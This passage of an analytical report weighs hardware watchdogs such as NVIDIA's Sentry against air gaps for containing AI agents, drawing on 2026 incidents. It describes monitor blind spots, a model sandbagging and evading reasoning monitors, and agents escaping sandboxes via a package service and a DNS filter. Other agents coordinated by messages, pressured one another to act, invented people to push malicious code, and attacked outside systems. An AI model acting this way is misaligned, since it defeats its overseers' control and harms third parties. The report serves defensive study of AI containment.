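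A watchdog also becomes more useful as a test allows more outside access. During the first stage, with simulated targets, the air gap prevents harm outside and the watchdog mainly protects the test itself. Once the evaluators let the agent connect to a list of approved destinations, the air gap is gone and the watchdog has to enforce that list. By then the evaluators would have seen how the agent responds to obstacles and could adjust the rules accordingly.

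If a watchdog were used in an air-gapped system, its updates and new rules would have to arrive on inspected media. An outside service could no longer revoke an agent's access, so someone at the site would need the authority and the means to do it.

Encryption creates a harder conflict at SL5. Thiergart and colleagues want data to stay encrypted until it reaches the accelerator, so that nothing along the way can read it, but Sentry has to decrypt prompts on the DPU to inspect them. An operator could inspect each prompt before encrypting it, or trust the DPU with the keys, which would give a thief another device to attack.

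## Whether a watchdog can recognise harmful activity and stop it in time

Unlike an air gap, a watchdog on a live connection has to decide repeatedly which of an agent's requests are harmful, and act before the harm occurs. Supporters of Sentry and supporters of the air gap first disagree about whether it can. If it can, disconnection has major drawbacks and adds little protection. Otherwise, a separate processor only protects a monitor that fails for other reasons. Customers might also object less to being locked in to a single supplier if the device works.

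### Rules and judgements

Some checks have a definite answer. If a rule forbids an agent to contact a certain address, the watchdog compares the address in each request with the rule and always gets the same result for the same address. The operator can test the rule by sending a forbidden request. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on its AI model Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes a similar practice. When two machines must not exchange network traffic, an automatic test checks that new infrastructure code doesn't allow them to. A rule can still be badly written, but correcting it fixes every later case.

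Other checks require judgement. Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example has permission to edit both the program and its tests. It could make the failing test pass by deleting the lines that check the country code. The rules would allow this, because the agent would only be opening a file, removing some text and saving it. The change is useful if the test was wrong and harmful otherwise, and a watchdog cannot determine which from an address or file name. Somebody has to read the change alongside the task, and two programmers might disagree about whether it is harmful.

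Harm that builds up over many requests is harder still to recognise. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's commentary on ai.rud.is, Anthropic wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days because a hacking campaign can consist of requests that each look harmless. Anthropic has also seen attackers use a stolen account or key against the customer who owned it, and caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests. A watchdog that checks each message and then discards it would miss those attacks.

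Operators can turn some judgements into rules. They might limit an agent to 100 customer records an hour, or bar it from contacting outside addresses once it has read any customer record. Both rules are unambiguous, but neither depends on why the agent wants the data. They would hold up an agent with a legitimate job, such as preparing a mailing to every customer. An agent that took 99 records an hour, meanwhile, could collect 2,376 a day without breaking the first rule.

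### What software monitors have caught

The most informative figures on how well monitors recognise harmful activity come from those that Anthropic runs in software. These figures are relevant to Sentry's classifiers, which have to make the same kind of judgement wherever they run, but they don't show whether a separate processor would protect a monitor from tampering.

The worst result for monitoring comes from Axios, which attributes it to Anthropic's reporting on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic put 40 specially designed simulated attacks through ten monitoring trials. The monitor missed 20 of them every time, caught eight every time, and caught the other 12 in only some trials. Axios also says the monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour, which fits the other figures only if catching an attack once in ten trials counts as a success. If every attack went through all ten trials, the monitor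 made between 92 and 188 detections in 400 attempts, an average detection rate of between 23% and 47% per attempt.

The monitor repeatedly missed the same attacks, which is more worrying than its average catch rate. If it had a 35% chance of catching each attack on every trial, fewer than one of the 40 attacks would be expected to escape all ten trials. Instead, 20 did, which suggests that the monitor had blind spots and was not just unlucky. Repeating the same check or moving it to a DPU would not remove those blind spots.

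An appendix to Anthropic's February report gives much better results from what the company calls an early pilot evaluation. The monitor caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks, 98% of 46 in a second set and all 37 in a third, simpler set. The research nonprofit METR (2026) reviewed both the February report and a version dated 3 March, and expected the public text to change to resemble the later one. The lower figures may come from the March version. Either way, the difference shows that a detection rate means little without some measure of how difficult the attacks were.

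Detection rates also fall when an attacker can adapt. In April 2026 Anthropic reported on a monitor that checks its models during training for "reward hacks", tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly. The monitor caught about 90% of the hacks in the test. Among hacks it had caught reliably, a single adversarial rewrite brought none below the threshold for a serious alarm, but repeated rewriting brought about 40% below it. Anthropic considers the repeated version unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. That is a fair point about training, but an agent facing a live watchdog could still learn something from each refusal, even though it would get less feedback than the test provided.

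A monitor also has to read the traffic that contains the harmful activity. In February, Anthropic's monitor ran on at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of its employees. By August, according to ai.rud.is, coverage was 100% for one category of internal traffic, 0.2% for another and 0.02% for the rest. If an agent takes ten harmful actions, a monitor that reads a random 10% of all actions has a 65% chance of reading at least one of the ten. If it reads 0.2%, the chance is 2%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

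According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledged that its system had "some simple ways to disable monitoring". A METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking the system found several more weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. A watchdog on the only path to the model has an advantage here, because it receives every message and the agent can't switch it off from the host.

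Judging every message well takes a lot of computing power. Anthropic's monitors are large models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8. A DPU with 64 processor cores almost certainly couldn't run a model of that size on all its traffic. It could use smaller classifiers, which would probably make more mistakes, or send the messages to a large model on other accelerators. The second option should improve judgement, but the watchdog would then depend on another system that the operator has to keep out of the agent's reach.

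### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Reading it can make a difficult judgement easy. If the coding agent writes that it is deleting the check because a proper fix would take too long, the monitor doesn't have to infer the reason from the change.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, says the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and sometimes got past the monitors in certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text, so the company thinks the risk may largely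 be limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

These results come mostly from tests that told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break security restrictions. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but the count is harder to interpret because the model has also become better at avoiding flags. Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that the trend worried him deeply and that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack.

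Gizmodo quotes another finding from Astra's system card, the technical document that accompanies the model. In one evaluation, telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its written reasoning disproportionately. This gives some support to NVIDIA's wish to keep agents from knowing about Sentry.

A customer's watchdog may not receive the model's full reasoning. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning by default, partly to stop rivals from training their own models on the original. With Claude Fable 5, a second model also paraphrases some of the text Claude writes between tool calls. A DPU at a bank that uses Claude would therefore receive a shortened version, while Anthropic could monitor the original. This gives Anthropic better evidence for deciding when to cut off the bank's server, although the bank is better placed to do it.

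### Rare harm and false alarms

Even an accurate watchdog can produce mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. The watchdog detects 90% of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. If it halts an agent at every alarm, it will halt agents about 1,000 times a day for harmless actions and nine times for harmful ones.

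- Correct halts: 10 × 0.9 = 9 a day.
- Wrong halts: 999,990 × 0.001, or about 1,000 a day.
- Share of halts that are correct: 9 out of 1,009, or about 0.9%.

If a person needs ten minutes to check each wrong halt, checking them all takes about 167 hours a day, which is full-time work for 21 people.

If the watchdog raised a hundredth as many false alarms, on 0.001% of harmless actions, it would still make nine correct halts a day but only ten wrong ones. About 47% of its halts would then be correct, and one person could check all 19 in a little more than three hours. Raising detection from 90% to 100% instead would add one correct halt a day and leave all 1,000 wrong ones.

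A change that reduces false alarms often reduces detection too. Anthropic's August system passes its alarms through a second stage, which by thezvi's account removed all but about one in 185 false alarms. But in two cases it also discarded most of the correct alarms. A filter with the same effect on the first watchdog in the example might leave three correct halts and five wrong ones. Thezvi considers random losses tolerable, because a model that misbehaves often will still trigger some alarms. Losses that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because an agent could learn to exploit the pattern.

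False alarms also make people less careful. Anthropic says its employees' approval of agents' commands is a weak safeguard even against simply disguised malicious commands, probably because almost none of the commands they review are malicious. Better-behaved agents could make this worse. If harmful actions in the example fell from ten a day to one, the company would be safer, but even the improved watchdog would make about ten wrong halts for each correct one, giving staff more reason to dismiss an alarm.

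An operator can allow for this by requiring stronger evidence for more disruptive responses. With the first set of figures, the watchdog makes about 111 wrong halts for every correct one. Automatic halts are then worthwhile only if a correct halt prevents more than 111 times the harm that a wrong halt causes. That could be true of a leaked customer database but probably not of a deleted test. Refusing one request is less disruptive than quarantining an agent, so it can rest on weaker evidence. Halting accelerators that serve 100 agents should require much stronger evidence.

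### Refusal before the act and quarantine after it

Even if Sentry's quarantine takes only a few milliseconds, as NVIDIA claims, a large leak can happen first. At BlueField-4's full speed of 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second, one gigabyte can pass in ten milliseconds, enough for a million customer records of one kilobyte each. The two-terabyte model from the earlier air-gap example would take 20 seconds. These are worst cases, since most companies have much slower internet connections. A 10-gigabit-per-second line would carry 12.5 megabytes in ten milliseconds, or 12,500 records.

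An inline check that takes ten milliseconds only delays a request, because no data leaves until the check approves the request. If a watchdog instead quarantines an agent after detecting a harmful request, and the quarantine takes ten milliseconds, the agent can send data during that time. A password fits into a single network packet, so even a very fast quarantine can come too late to protect it.

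The delays from inline checks add up. If a classifier takes 200 milliseconds and a task involves 500 requests, the agent finishes 100 seconds later. A large model that needs five seconds for each decision would add about 42 minutes. The operator could limit slow checks to actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and uploads, and review the rest afterwards. Anthropic sets similar priorities for its after-the-event reviews. Its August system sampled 25% of the potentially consequential tool calls from its most common coding agents, compared with 0.2% of its other internal traffic that involved tools.

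People take far longer than hardware to assess an alarm. Axios reports that responders at OpenAI have to pause the activity that triggered an alarm unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent making one request per second could make 1,800 more in that time.

Noticing that something is wrong is often the slowest part of stopping it. In April 2026 contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers obtained a key that gave them access to its models for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to ai.rud.is. Responding in milliseconds would have shortened the contractors' access by at most those 90 minutes. Fixed rules allow much sooner detection, because a watchdog can apply them to the first forbidden request.

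### What a halt leaves untouched

Halting the accelerators doesn't recall an email, reverse a payment or remove a program the agent has installed on somebody else's server. If the agent has copied a password to another machine, another person or program can still use it there.

An agent can start other agents, perhaps on different servers or with a model from another supplier, and these may carry on with their existing instructions after the first agent is stopped. To stop the whole group, the operator needs a record of which agent started which, and that record may be missing when the operator needs it. At Anthropic, unmonitored agents deleted a large number of computing jobs, and, according to ai.rud.is, staff learned about the agents only from the deletion.

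A sudden stop can itself cause damage. Suppose an agent is moving customer records between databases and deletes each batch before writing the new copy. Stopping it between those steps could lose the batch. A well-designed database prevents this by treating both steps as one operation, but an agent that writes its own scripts may not use that protection.

### Revoking credentials

An operator can also revoke an agent's credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give it access to services). The operator tells the service, or the system that issues the credentials, to stop accepting them. The service itself then blocks the agent, so revocation works even if the agent or a copied key is on a machine with no watchdog.

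MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, the Salesforce product mentioned earlier, takes this approach. According to Axios, an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios reports no test results to support this.

The table compares revocation with the other responses, assuming that the operator has correctly identified the agent.

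| Response | A program the agent left running on its host | A copied password in use on another machine | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing one request inline | Continues | Still works | Continue |
| Quarantining the agent | Can continue without network access | Still works | Continue |
| Halting the accelerators | Continues on the host's CPU | Still works | Stop if they depend on those accelerators |
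| Revoking the agent's credentials | Continues, but loses access to services that require those credentials | Stops working once the service applies the change | Lose access if they share the credentials |

Revoking a credential can take time to work. Many services accept a signed token until it expires, without checking again with the system that issued it. If a token is valid for an hour, a thief may be able to use it for up to an hour after the operator revokes it. Anthropic requires users of its privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour, which limits this period. It also rejects operations on sensitive resources unless they come from approved network locations, so a stolen credential should be useless on an attacker's own machine.

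The operator also has to know which credentials to revoke. An agent may have found another employee's password or opened an account in a false name, and neither would be on the operator's list. Some public websites require no credentials. If 20 agents share one key, revoking it stops all 20. Giving each agent its own credentials avoids this, and keeping the real keys out of the agent's reach, as OpenShell does, makes them harder to copy.

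Quarantine and revocation work well together. Quarantine stops the agent from using an unknown password through its own server, and revocation disables known credentials that have already left the server. But both usually begin only after a person or system has recognised the harm, so neither makes up for a monitor that misses it.

### What an independent trial should measure

NVIDIA's published figures for Sentry cover speed and capacity, but not how often its classifiers catch harmful activity or interrupt ordinary work. An independent laboratory would have to publish detection, false-alarm and delay figures from a single trial with fixed settings. Otherwise, a supplier could report a high detection rate from a sensitive setting and a low false-alarm rate from a less sensitive one.

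The laboratory could test the fixed rules by sending a large set of permitted and forbidden requests and counting the errors. Testing the classifiers requires attacks that NVIDIA has not seen in advance, including some by testers who can change their approach after each refusal. The laboratory should repeat each attack and report how many the watchdog catches always, sometimes and never, because an average would hide blind spots like those in Anthropic's results.

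The trial would also have to be large. If a watchdog catches half of 40 attacks, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points. With 400 attacks, it falls to about five. Measuring the false alarm rate takes far more data. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001%, a watchdog would have to process about 300,000 harmless actions without a false alarm. These actions should come from real work, because simple test tasks would probably cause fewer false alarms than a company's usual mix of urgent fixes and odd requests.

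The laboratory should measure the delay from the agent's first harmful act until the agent can do no more harm, and report separate figures for inline refusal and quarantine. It could also run one copy of a classifier on the host and another on the DPU, and let the agent take over the host halfway through the test. Any difference in what the two copies catch after the takeover would measure the benefit of the separate processor.

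## What the 2026 escapes show about watchdogs and air gaps

Until somebody publishes such a trial, the best evidence on barriers comes from real incidents. During 2026, agents being tested or trained at several organisations reached external systems without permission. Supporters of watchdogs and supporters of air gaps also disagree about whether a barrier can hold while it leaves any connection in place, and these incidents bear on that question.

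None of the systems whose set-up is public had an air gap. OpenAI's agents got out through a service they had permission to use, and later by getting past a filter. Anthropic's and Meta's used connections left open by mistake, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately switched on internet access. NVIDIA announced Sentry only after all these events. Any statement about what a watchdog or an air gap would have changed is therefore an inference.

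### A permitted service at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install code libraries from an internal OpenAI package service, which could reach the internet to fetch new packages. According to OpenAI, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to get online, looked for solutions to their tasks and broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 production servers.

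One episode supports the case for separation. On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt. They kept working even though the agent controlled its own machine, much as NVIDIA argues a separate processor would. The agent then got out through the package service, which the rules allowed it to contact.

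The activity gave OpenAI several chances to intervene:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the package service as a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who later handled the July security response did not know how significant this was.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and the message board, but advised that the run did not have to stop.
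- On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the package service. Staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it, so they rebuilt it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents were back on the internet. Early on 11 July they obtained the first secrets from Hugging Face's production servers.
- On 19 July, another alert led to the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents to the breach. Hugging Face had announced it three days earlier.

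The agents were online for more than three days before they got into Hugging Face, and for 11 days before the alert that exposed them. A quarantine that took an hour would have been fast enough, but nobody ordered one. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) gives a similar interpretation, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also stresses the missed warnings. Most of the evidence about those warnings comes from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

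OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's present monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI did not run that monitoring on the July tests. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying what the agents had done, and the June alert shows that staff can receive a warning and still let a test continue.

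An air gap would almost certainly have protected Hugging Face. It might also have caused little inconvenience, because OpenAI could have copied the packages in advance and the tests did not depend on live websites. But it would have done little to protect OpenAI's own systems. By 19 July agents had gained administrator control of an internal research cluster, and they could have attempted the same attack behind an air gap.

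OpenAI has since removed the package service from this research environment. It now bars high-risk work from reaching the internet directly or indirectly, though some of that work may still use a cache of internet content. This is closer to an air gap than the July arrangement, but it relies on a service between the agents and the outside.

### Whether NVIDIA's tools would have prevented it

Justin Boitano, a vice president at NVIDIA, claims that the company's platform could have prevented the Hugging Face incident. None of NVIDIA's published figures for Sentry test that claim. Whether he is right depends on which rule OpenAI would have written and where it would have put the device.

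A list of approved addresses on the agents' servers would not have been enough, because the package service would have been on it. A stricter rule could have let agents download named packages and refused every other kind of request. OpenAI tried something similar on 5 and 6 July, when it blocked the flaws it knew about and restricted the requests agents could make to the service, but the agents escaped again two days later.

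A watchdog on the package service's server would probably have done better. It could have let the service contact only outside sites that supply packages, no matter how the agents had manipulated it. The first outside page they reached on 8 July belonged to a public bug tracker, which such a rule should have blocked. If the service had a legitimate reason to download from Hugging Face, OpenAI would have needed a narrower rule for that site, such as one allowing downloads but not logins or uploads.

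Argus, the part of Sentry that reads a host's memory, would also have suited the package service, because that service normally runs the same programs every day. Between 26 June and 4 July, agents added extensions to the service that let them run commands on it, and Argus might have detected those commands. Argus would have raised constant alarms on the agents' servers, because a hacking test consists largely of running unapproved programs. A classifier trained to spot hacking would also have raised constant alarms there, because hacking was the assigned task.

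Boitano's claim is therefore believable if the watchdog is in the right place, has the right rule and is allowed to block traffic without waiting for staff. But OpenAI would first have had to recognise the package service as a way out. Once it had, an ordinary firewall beside the service could have enforced the same list of destinations.

The separate processor might have mattered more on 19 July. Agents with administrator control of the research cluster used stolen credentials that OpenAI's cloud accepted to create new connections, which may have exposed part of the cluster to the internet. A boundary that even the cluster's administrators could not change might have stopped them if it covered the cloud network as well as the servers.

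### Connections left open by mistake

Anthropic's incidents had a simpler cause, a misunderstanding with a contractor, Irregular, that left an internet connection open. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during tests that Irregular had built. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

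Anthropic found the three breaches only when it reviewed 141,006 past runs after OpenAI's disclosure. The earliest dated from April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The first review found six harmful runs, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the runs would have had roughly a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. A watchdog that refused all outside connections by default would probably have stopped every one of these runs at its first attempt to go online, without relying on sampling or having to detect an attack.

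Someone has to give the watchdog the right rule. If Irregular believed that Anthropic wanted the models to have internet access, it could have configured a watchdog to allow that access. A second company's device helps only if its rules come from someone who hasn't made the same mistake. A cheaper safeguard is to try to contact an outside address from the test machine before each run and cancel the run if the attempt succeeds.

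Anthropic believes that isolating the tests from the internet, as it had intended, would have prevented all four incidents. This is a good argument for an air gap, but Anthropic thought the tests were already isolated. Someone would still have to check an air gap, though a missing cable is easier to check than a set of software permissions. An air gap would also have required the models and Irregular's test network to be at the same site, so a developer that wants outside testers would have to send them its weights or bring their equipment in.

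When Anthropic later ran its monitors on the first three incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have stopped two of the three. A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards missed the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library and 15 real systems ran it. It wrongly treated the setting as simulated because the model kept writing that it was. Sentry's classifiers might make the same error, since they would also read text written by the model, but a rule based on destinations would not depend on that text.

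An operator also cannot count on the agent to stop when a barrier fails. In July Anthropic attributed the attacks mainly to Claude's belief that the targets were part of the exercise, but in September it withdrew that explanation as too confident. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped on its own in the original test but continued the attack in most reruns.

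Meta had a similar incident, also in a test by Irregular. According to TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?*, a misconfiguration gave the model internet access, and it attacked another company's systems. Alex Goller of the security vendor Illumio says the model "didn't need to be clever" and recommends watching outgoing traffic for connections that the task doesn't require. A watchdog or an air gap would probably have prevented this incident under the same conditions as Anthropic's.

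The Google case is harder to use. Green (2026) mentions in one sentence of *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that Google "coaxed" its Gemini model into attacking some websites. He names no barrier that the model got past, and an attack that the tester encouraged is weak evidence about containment.

### Deliberate access at AISI

AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test mentioned earlier, in which nothing escaped. The institute tested seven models on two simulated networks, in 122 runs, and left the internet connection on so that agents could download tools. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

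Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). The other two came from one of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm, but admits that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

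The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI says that dedicated real-time monitoring of the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

A watchdog would probably have had its clearest advantage over an air gap in this incident. A rule that let agents read from code-sharing sites but not create accounts, send messages or propose changes would have blocked most of the harmful actions. Agents could still have searched the web and downloaded tools, which was why they were connected. AISI says it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. An air gap would have protected everyone outside but made the evaluation less realistic, as described earlier.

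Reading can do harm too, because some sites change something when a visitor opens a link. An agent can also hide a message in the address of a page it requests. AISI would have had to approve sites one by one, and a long list would have contained mistakes.

### A filter at OpenAI in September

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Green reports that the agent used DNS to reach an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI responded by pausing training of its latest internal model. He doesn't say how OpenAI caught the agent.

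The filter was the barrier, so the incident is direct evidence that a barrier that inspects traffic can miss an unusual kind. A watchdog could have the same weakness. Tower, Sentry's message gateway, would not have helped unless OpenAI had also sent the DNS requests through a device that answered only for approved names. With an air gap, no outside system could have answered the requests.

It also matters what an agent can connect to. If a quarantine cuts the agent off from its model, it could use a chatbot instead. In OpenAI's case, an agent contacted a chatbot, but that doesn't show that any agent has kept running this way.

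### Green's worm and the case for better sandboxes

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, says he is mainly refereeing other people's arguments about AI safety. He harshly criticizes OpenAI's slow response, noting that when the company rebuilt the package service, it left a known operating system flaw unrepaired for agents to use later. But in a passage that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced, Green raises a problem that a faster repair would not have solved.

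OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes but could leave instructions for one another in the shared package service, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. Green asks readers to imagine email, Slack or shared documents in place of the package service, and people's personal AI assistants in place of the research agents. That setup has the ingredients of a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, though here the worm would be text that persuades each agent to pass it on. Green cites OpenAI research in which models spread such text, but he adds that nobody has seen it happen outside a laboratory.

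The July records support the part about influence. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. AISI saw something similar when one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. But several of OpenAI's agents refused to take part, and some destroyed data to stop others from transferring it. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that the software and instructions it gives customers could cut its agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Assistants in ordinary use may therefore be much harder to influence than Green's comparison suggests.

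If he is right, a watchdog that guards one server would have the difficult task of judging whether a text file that an agent reads from a permitted service is an instruction from another agent. Quarantining the agent that wrote the message would leave the message in place. An air gap would keep a worm from leaving the site but not from spreading inside it. Giving each agent its own copy of the package service would be more reliable, because agents could no longer leave each other messages there and nobody would have to judge them. That would work for research but not for email, which people use because others can write to them.

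TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* blames badly built sandboxes. The chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, wrote the article, so he has an interest in persuading readers that better environments would solve the problem. He argues that the OpenAI incident would have gone very differently in a properly configured sandbox, and he uses a public scoring scheme called the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy to define proper configuration.

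The scheme divides a sandbox into seven layers, such as files, network access and credentials, and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4. A 0 means no enforcement, and a 1 means the agent can ignore the restriction. At 2, software outside the agent's control enforces the restriction, but an operator can reconfigure it. At 3, the operating system's kernel enforces the restriction irreversibly. At 4, the thing to protect does not exist inside the sandbox.

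The author uses OpenAI's public statements to give its network boundary a 2 and its handling of credentials a 0 or 1, but admits that he can't score most of the environment. OpenAI's technical report later supplied some of the missing information, and it supports the low score for credentials. Many workloads shared one set of credentials for the package service, and agents used those credentials to build their message board.

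His diagnosis fits Anthropic and Meta well, since their agents used connections that should not have existed. It fits OpenAI less well, because OpenAI had tested the sandbox and its agents used flaws that nobody had known about, though better separation between workloads would have slowed them down. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) cites a test in which a model repeatedly broke out of a standard virtual machine. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf product has too many features an agent can attack, and that even a display gives it more to attack.

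The two sides are closer than the article's title suggests. One of the author's examples of a 4 is a sandbox with no network device, which is an air gap around a single machine unless the machine can pass data out some other way. If the most capable agents need a 4, then for network access, the advice to build better sandboxes amounts to disconnecting those agents. He also notes that the scheme doesn't score what happens after containment fails or how quickly a warning reaches a person, which were OpenAI's most damaging weaknesses.

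### The incidents side by side

The last two columns are inferences, and both assume the operator had set up the barrier before the test. Google's case is missing because Green describes no barrier.

| Incident | Barrier in place (none was an air gap) | How it came to light | Probable effect of a watchdog | Probable effect of an air gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Sandbox with a permitted package service | OpenAI's alert of 19 July, after earlier warnings | Prevents the breach if it limits where the package service can connect | Protects Hugging Face, but not OpenAI's own cluster |
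| Anthropic, four incidents from January onwards | Intended isolation, with the internet left open by mistake | Anthropic's review of past runs | Prevents them if it refuses connections by default; no help if its rules repeat the mistake | Prevents them if somebody checks the gap |
| Meta, summer | The same | Meta disclosed it; TechRadar gives no details of detection | The same as for Anthropic | The same as for Anthropic |
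| AISI, 25–28 July | Sandbox with unrestricted internet access | General security monitoring | Blocks most of the actions and leaves research and downloads possible | Prevents all of them, but changes what the test measures |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Filter on DNS | OpenAI caught the agent | Prevents it only if the rules also cover DNS | Prevents it |

### An experiment that would decide

Comparing these incidents can't show whether a connected barrier is good enough, because the models, tasks and mistakes all differed. A laboratory could answer much of that question by running the same escape test behind each barrier. To protect outsiders, it would put the whole experiment inside a real air gap and build an imitation internet there, with a code-sharing site, a chatbot and a copy of a site like Hugging Face. An agent would "escape" by reaching any of these without permission.

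The test should include tasks that have no solution. At OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The laboratory would also plant flaws in the package service and keep them secret from whoever set up the barriers.

It could then compare five arrangements:

1. A sandbox with a package service that can reach the imitation internet, as at OpenAI.
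2. The same, with strict network rules in software on the agents' host.
3. The same rules on a watchdog beside the agents' host.
4. A further watchdog beside the package service.
5. No connection between the agents' network and the imitation internet, with all packages copied in beforehand.

Comparing arrangements 2 and 3 would show what the separate processor adds, and comparing 3 and 4 would show how much its location matters. The laboratory should repeat each arrangement with one deliberate error, such as a permission that should have been removed, since plain mistakes caused the incidents at Anthropic and Meta. For arrangement 5, the error might be a wireless card left switched on.

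Suppose 21% of runs without a watchdog end in an escape, the rate at which Mythos 5 misbehaved at AISI, and a watchdog halves that rate. The laboratory would need about 190 runs of each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If a watchdog allowed no escapes in 190 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.6%. Each run would also need its own copy of the package service. Otherwise one agent could tell the rest how it got out, and the laboratory would count a single failure many times. In a separate set of runs, the laboratory could let groups of agents share a service and count each group once.

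Agents may realise that the internet is simulated, which undermines many tests of a model's character. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, for example, newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This matters much less here because the experiment tests the barrier, and an agent that feels free to attack tests it harder.

The laboratory should also count how many of the solvable tasks the agents complete behind each barrier. If agents complete 70% of them with a watchdog and 68% with no connection, an operator gives up little by disconnecting. If they complete only 30% with no connection, the operator has a reason to accept some risk of escape, which the experiment will also have measured.

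## Who may order a halt

Two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, staff traced an alert to one of the company's tests and advised that the test did not have to stop. A faster device would not have changed that advice. The dispute about watchdogs is therefore also about who should control the switch, and whether anyone should be able to halt a machine against its owner's wishes.

### Operator, supplier or government

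The table compares the three possible holders on the three threats from the beginning: an agent that exceeds its task, an intruder who takes over a server, and an owner who wants to evade a rule.

| Holder | Straying agent | Intruder | Evasive owner | Abuse it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Can stop it within seconds | Can cut off the server, if the switch is outside the host | No help, because the operator may be the one evading the rule | Ignoring alarms to keep a profitable system running; spying on staff |
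| Supplier | Little help, because it doesn't know the task | Can help only if it learns of the intrusion | Can stop a smuggled chip that needs its permission to run | Putting pressure on customers, or on whole countries |
| Government | Usually too slow | Usually too slow | Can compel an owner within its borders | Punishing critics or favouring a rival company |

Sentry monitors prompts by decrypting and inspecting them, so an employer that uses it to control agents can also spy on its staff by reading what they ask the agents.

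A supplier with the power to halt accelerators may end up using it on behalf of its home government. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive that month after President Trump had lobbied the directors. The episode had nothing to do with disabling chips, but a foreign customer could reasonably wonder whether the company would refuse a president who asked it to disable them.

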